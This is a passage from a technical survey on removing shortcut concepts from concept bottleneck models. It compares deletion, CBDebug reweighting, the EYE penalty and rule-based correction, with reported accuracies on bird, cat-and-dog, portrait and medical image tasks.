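Deletion works in the first row because the rule already contained the right concept. The other two rows match the two main failures that Enouen and Galhotra (2025) describe in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, the full version of *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*. The model may have relied too heavily on the deleted concept to do well without it, or the remaining concepts may carry the same information.

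Early results for deletion were encouraging. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned existing image networks into concept-based models and let people edit the concepts. They report that editing significantly improved accuracy on data with different correlations, without retraining. They also propose a hybrid model, in which a second predictor uses the network's internal values to correct the concept-based prediction. Deleting the concept "beach" from a hybrid model wouldn't change the second predictor, which could still respond to beaches.

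Enouen and Galhotra found that deleting spurious concepts can also do harm. They asked six computer science graduate students to mark spurious concepts in two kinds of model. PIP-Net uses typical image patches as concepts, while the other kind, introduced by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, uses short texts such as "forest". The tasks were to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the shortcut, and cats from dogs in the MetaShift dataset, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the shortcut.

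Deleting the marked concepts raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on both tasks, but lowered the text-based model's from 25.8% to 13.9% on the birds and from 84.5% to 73.9% on the cats and dogs. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the text-based model got worse because it used only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, and relied on the background instead of useful concepts.

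Text-based concepts also tend to carry each other's information. Their values usually come from CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) shows that CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" are strongly correlated, so "tail" gets a high score even for pictures of a cat's face. If the scores for "beach" and "gull-like body" are correlated in the same way, deleting "beach" leaves some information about the beach in the model through the "gull-like body" score.

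Even so, Kazmierczak and colleagues report good results from deleting concepts. Their model merges correlated concepts into a few groups and predicts the class from the groups. A group's score can include pairs of concepts as well as single ones, and deleting a concept removes every pair that contains it. On the waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, deletion did about as well as methods that require retraining or a label for the shortcut in each image. Kazmierczak and colleagues had divided the concepts for these tests into spurious and non-spurious ones, so they could probably delete all the background concepts together, whereas the students had to find them.

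Removing part of a network's internal representation may also leave traces. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes how to remove the dimension that stores a concept, but expects the concept to have left a lasting and possibly detectable imprint on the other dimensions.

### Retraining without the concept

Retraining lets the model replace a removed concept, but the replacement may be another proxy. After the students removed background concepts such as "forest" and "tree" from the text-based bird model, retraining on the same images added "bamboo" as a sign of a landbird. In the model for cats and dogs, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as a sign of a cat. The students had seen only the concepts the original model relied on, so they could not reject these substitutes in advance.

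*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates the model that training without a concept would have produced, which takes less computation than retraining. But if the retrained model would have used the concept "bamboo", an accurate estimate of that model will use it too.

Avoiding substitutes requires breaking the correlation in the training data. Enouen and Galhotra do this with a method called CBDebug, which needs no labels for the shortcut:

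1. Run every training image through the concept detectors and record the scores of the removed concepts.
2. Make a second copy of these scores and the class labels, and shuffle the labels in the copy. The removed concepts no longer predict the label there.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two copies apart. If η is its estimate of the probability that an example comes from the shuffled copy, give the example the weight η/(1 − η).
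4. Edit some of the images with low weights by mixing in pictures or patches of the removed concepts. For example, a waterbird on water may get some bamboo while keeping its label.
5. Retrain on the weighted and edited images.

With an ideal classifier, the weight in the third step is

P(label) · P(removed concepts) / P(label and removed concepts),

which is how common a combination would be if the two were independent, divided by how common it is. In the squares-and-circles data, red squares and circles of other colours get a weight of 0.25/0.475, or 0.53, while the rare red circles and squares of other colours get 0.25/0.025, or 10. Colour then has an information gain of zero, and a tree tests shape instead.

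The waterbird data have almost the same proportions, since 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water. The table compares the average weights for one student's list of removed concepts with the weights that would make background and label independent:

| Group | Training images | Average weight | Weight for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
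| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The weights reduce the correlation between background and label but don't remove it. After weighting, about 60% of waterbirds are on water, compared with 12% of landbirds. One likely reason the correlation remains is that the scores for "lake" or "beach" only roughly match the real background.

The results for the students' choices were as follows, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy in brackets:

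| Model and task | Original | Retrained on the same data | Reweighted only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% (92.3%) | 72.5% (92.4%) | 74.2% (93.2%) | 79.4% (93.7%) |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4% (80.9%) | 53.3% (81.2%) | 56.1% (81.8%) | 57.3% (82.3%) |
| Text concepts, birds | 25.8% (63.5%) | 33.2% (66.9%) | 55.6% (80.0%) | 51.9% (73.6%) |
| Text concepts, cats and dogs | 84.5% (92.9%) | 84.4% (93.1%) | 87.3% (93.1%) | 89.3% (93.4%) |

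CBDebug did better than ordinary retraining in every row. For the text-based bird model, reweighting alone did slightly better than the full method, but worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so this difference means little. In three of the four rows, worst-group accuracy remained at least 14 points below the average, so removing the marked concepts probably didn't remove all of the shortcut.

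### Penalising whatever experts don't trust

Someone has to recognise a shortcut before deleting it. Wang and colleagues instead start with a set of concepts C that experts know to be relevant. Anything else the model extracts from the input may be a useful unknown concept U or a shortcut S, and nobody can tell in advance which it is. A model restricted to C avoids shortcuts but loses whatever U would have added. Their concept-credible models can therefore use other features but are discouraged from doing so.

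One of the two proposed versions first predicts the target Y from C alone, then trains a second model on the remaining error. If Y = C + U and the shortcut S always equals C in training, the remaining error is U. S does not help predict U if the two are independent, but if they are correlated, the second model may use S in place of U.

The other version trains everything together with a penalty called EYE. Let θ_c be the weights on the trusted concepts and θ_x the weights on all other features. The penalty is

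‖θ_x‖₁ + √(‖θ_x‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖·‖₂² the sum of the squares. The other features count twice, so a model will use a trusted concept rather than an equally good untrusted feature.

Both versions rest on two assumptions. Changing the shortcut must not change the trusted concepts, and the shortcut must add no information about the target once those concepts are known. Wang and colleagues tested them on photographs of 200 bird species, adding visual noise whose strength was correlated with the species through the concepts. They then measured accuracy on test images with the same noise pattern and on clean images:

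| Model | Accuracy with the noise pattern | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Standard network plus trusted concepts | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Trusted concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Two-step version | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| EYE penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

Giving a standard network the trusted concepts helped but didn't stop it from using the noise. Both concept-credible models avoided using the noise and were more accurate than the model with only the trusted concepts.

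The models did less well on chest x-rays, where the task was to detect fluid in the lungs and the patient's sex was the shortcut. The trusted concepts came from a network trained to detect an enlarged heart. The EYE model was consistently better than the alternatives, but every model got worse when the correlation between sex and fluid was reversed. Sex predicted the diagnosis even when the concepts were known, which violates the second assumption.

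Colour violates this condition in the same way when the shape detector is noisy. This matters because Wang and colleagues choose the strongest penalty that doesn't make accuracy significantly worse than a standard model's on validation data with the training correlations. For the coloured shapes, the trusted concept (shape) is right on 90% of objects and colour on 95%. With a large validation set, this procedure would reject any penalty strong enough to make the model follow shape, so the model would keep relying on colour.

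### When penalties remove useful features

Hong and colleagues, whose analysis of L1 and L2 penalties came up in the section on correlated inputs, tested these methods with the same division into known concepts, unknown concepts and shortcuts. They assume that C and U together contain every cause of the target. In their main simulation, the target is

Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂.

The training data contain one shortcut, which they construct in three ways. In the test data, it is random.

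When S = 1.5C₁ − 0.5C₂, all the penalties worked. The known concepts contain all the information in the shortcut, and L1 and L2 here apply only to the other features, so the model can replace S with C without incurring a penalty.

When S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, the target equals 4C₁ + S, so the shortcut S summarises both unknown causes. As in the earlier example, L1 favours the shortcut and removes the real causes, while L2 divides the weight between the shortcut and the real causes. In the simulation, L1, L2 and EYE all increased the model's reliance on the shortcut. The L2 result contradicts the general guarantee that Hong and colleagues claim to prove and agrees with the earlier counterexample.

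The third shortcut was the target plus random noise, and the same three penalties failed. Only a penalty based on causal effects worked in all three cases, but the researchers had set those effects themselves. They gave the shortcut an effect of 0.001 and every other input an effect of 1, which penalises the shortcut a thousand times as heavily. The result is evidence that such a penalty works when someone already knows which input is the shortcut.

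In a further experiment, they varied the correlation between the shortcut and an unknown concept. The table gives mean squared errors on test data, where the shortcut is random:

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
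| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that penalties become less effective as this correlation grows. That is true of L2 and EYE, which did worse than no penalty at correlations of 0.15 and above, but L1 was almost perfect in every row except the last. Training error was close to zero in every case, so validation on data with the same correlations would not have revealed the problem.

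On real data, the results depended on the task. In one test, the colours of handwritten digits matched the labels in training but were reversed in the test data. Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the AUC by nearly 0.9, because the known concepts were enough for the task. In another test, the model had to decide whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first or contradicted it, and negation words were the shortcut. Penalties above 0.01 reduced reliance on negation but made the predictions worse, because the known concepts weren't enough for this task and the penalty also suppressed the unknown ones.

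The third test, predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, is weaker evidence about causes. Hong and colleagues called a variable a known concept if its correlation with the length of stay was above 0.1, and generated the ten shortcuts from the length of stay. These shortcuts were hard to remove with the penalties. In neural networks, the penalties failed even on the simulated shortcut that depended only on known concepts, so Hong and colleagues recommend using such penalties with simple models.

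### Correcting the network and extracting the rules again

Researchers can also correct a network's internal representation and use rules to check whether the correction worked. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried this on the waterbird data in *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Their method trains several small rule models to imitate the network, each on the images that suit it best, until the rules cover at least 90% of the images. A residual network handles the rest.

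They applied it in three steps:

1. **Detection.** They extracted rules from a network trained on the biased data. The network was right on 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. For one waterbird that it had misclassified as a landbird, the rule included the concept "forest".
2. **Correction.** They added layers that use regression to reduce the influence of the background concepts on the network's internal values, and trained the network further.
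3. **Verification.** They retrained the concept detectors on the corrected network and extracted new rules, which contained no background concepts.

The corrected network had a worst-group accuracy of 94.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. The new rule models correctly classified 89% to 91% of waterbirds on both backgrounds.

The absence of background concepts from the new rules is weaker evidence than it seems that the network stopped using them. Ghosh and colleagues allow a concept into the rules only if its detector reaches 70% on validation data. After the correction, all the background detectors fell below this threshold, so the new rules couldn't have contained "forest" even if the network still used it. If half of the images show water, a detector that recognises it 69% of the time still provides useful information, but the threshold excludes the concept.

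Rules can also mention only named concepts. If the shortcut were image noise, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and the list had no concept for noise, neither set of rules would reveal it. A named bird feature might also carry information about the background (see the earlier section on learned concepts). The rules also don't cover images sent to the residual network, which may still contain the shortcut.

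The similar accuracy on land and water is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the names or the threshold. However, for the rule models together with the residual network, Ghosh and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% and an average of 90.2%. Worst-group accuracy can't be higher than the average if both come from the same test, so these figures need explanation. The figures for the corrected network itself, 94.4% for the worst group and 95.0% on average, don't have this problem.

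### What removal costs

Removing a proxy lowers accuracy wherever the proxy would have kept working. For the coloured shapes, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points in the first factory. In the CelebA portraits, where the task is to tell blonde hair from dark and the shortcut is sex, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered the average from 76.2% to 68.7%. Average accuracy rose on the birds and on the cats and dogs, so a loss isn't inevitable. Enouen and Galhotra point out that an expert may want to keep a spurious concept that is known to work in practice.

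Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. In the squares-and-circles data, the 50 rare objects carry half of the total weight. By a common measure, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted objects have an effective sample size of 190. The learner is therefore more likely to pick up conditions that match the label by chance.

People also have to decide what to remove, and they don't always agree. Two students judged each model. For PIP-Net's image patches, they agreed 98% of the time on the birds and 82% on the cats and dogs, but for text concepts they agreed only 51% and 45% of the time. These tasks need little expertise, unlike judging a concept in a skin image. Labelling the concepts in every training image, the most useful remedy for joint reasoning shortcuts, takes far more time than deciding which concepts to remove.

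Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with a language model, GPT-3.5, which marked more concepts as spurious than the students did. When they deleted the concepts it marked from the bird model without reweighting, worst-group accuracy fell from 25.8% to 2.5%. With CBDebug, worst-group accuracy rose to 58.3%. On a set of skin images, CBDebug raised the AUC from 0.39 to 0.58, but guessing would give 0.5.

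A concept that looks odd may still be relevant. Wang and colleagues mention a model that used a "saber-sheath trachea", a windpipe narrowed from side to side, to recognise patients with a flare-up of chronic obstructive lung disease. This sign is a marker of severe disease, but most clinicians asked to list useful signs would name over-inflated lungs and leave it out. A reviewer who kept only the expected concepts would therefore delete it.

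The asthma rule shows that a condition can be misleading and still matter. In the invented figures from the earlier section, 20% of patients with asthma would die if sent home, but the model predicts a risk of 5%. Deleting "asthma" would raise that prediction to less than 10%, which is still far too low. The condition should therefore stay in the model, with a corrected estimate of its effect.
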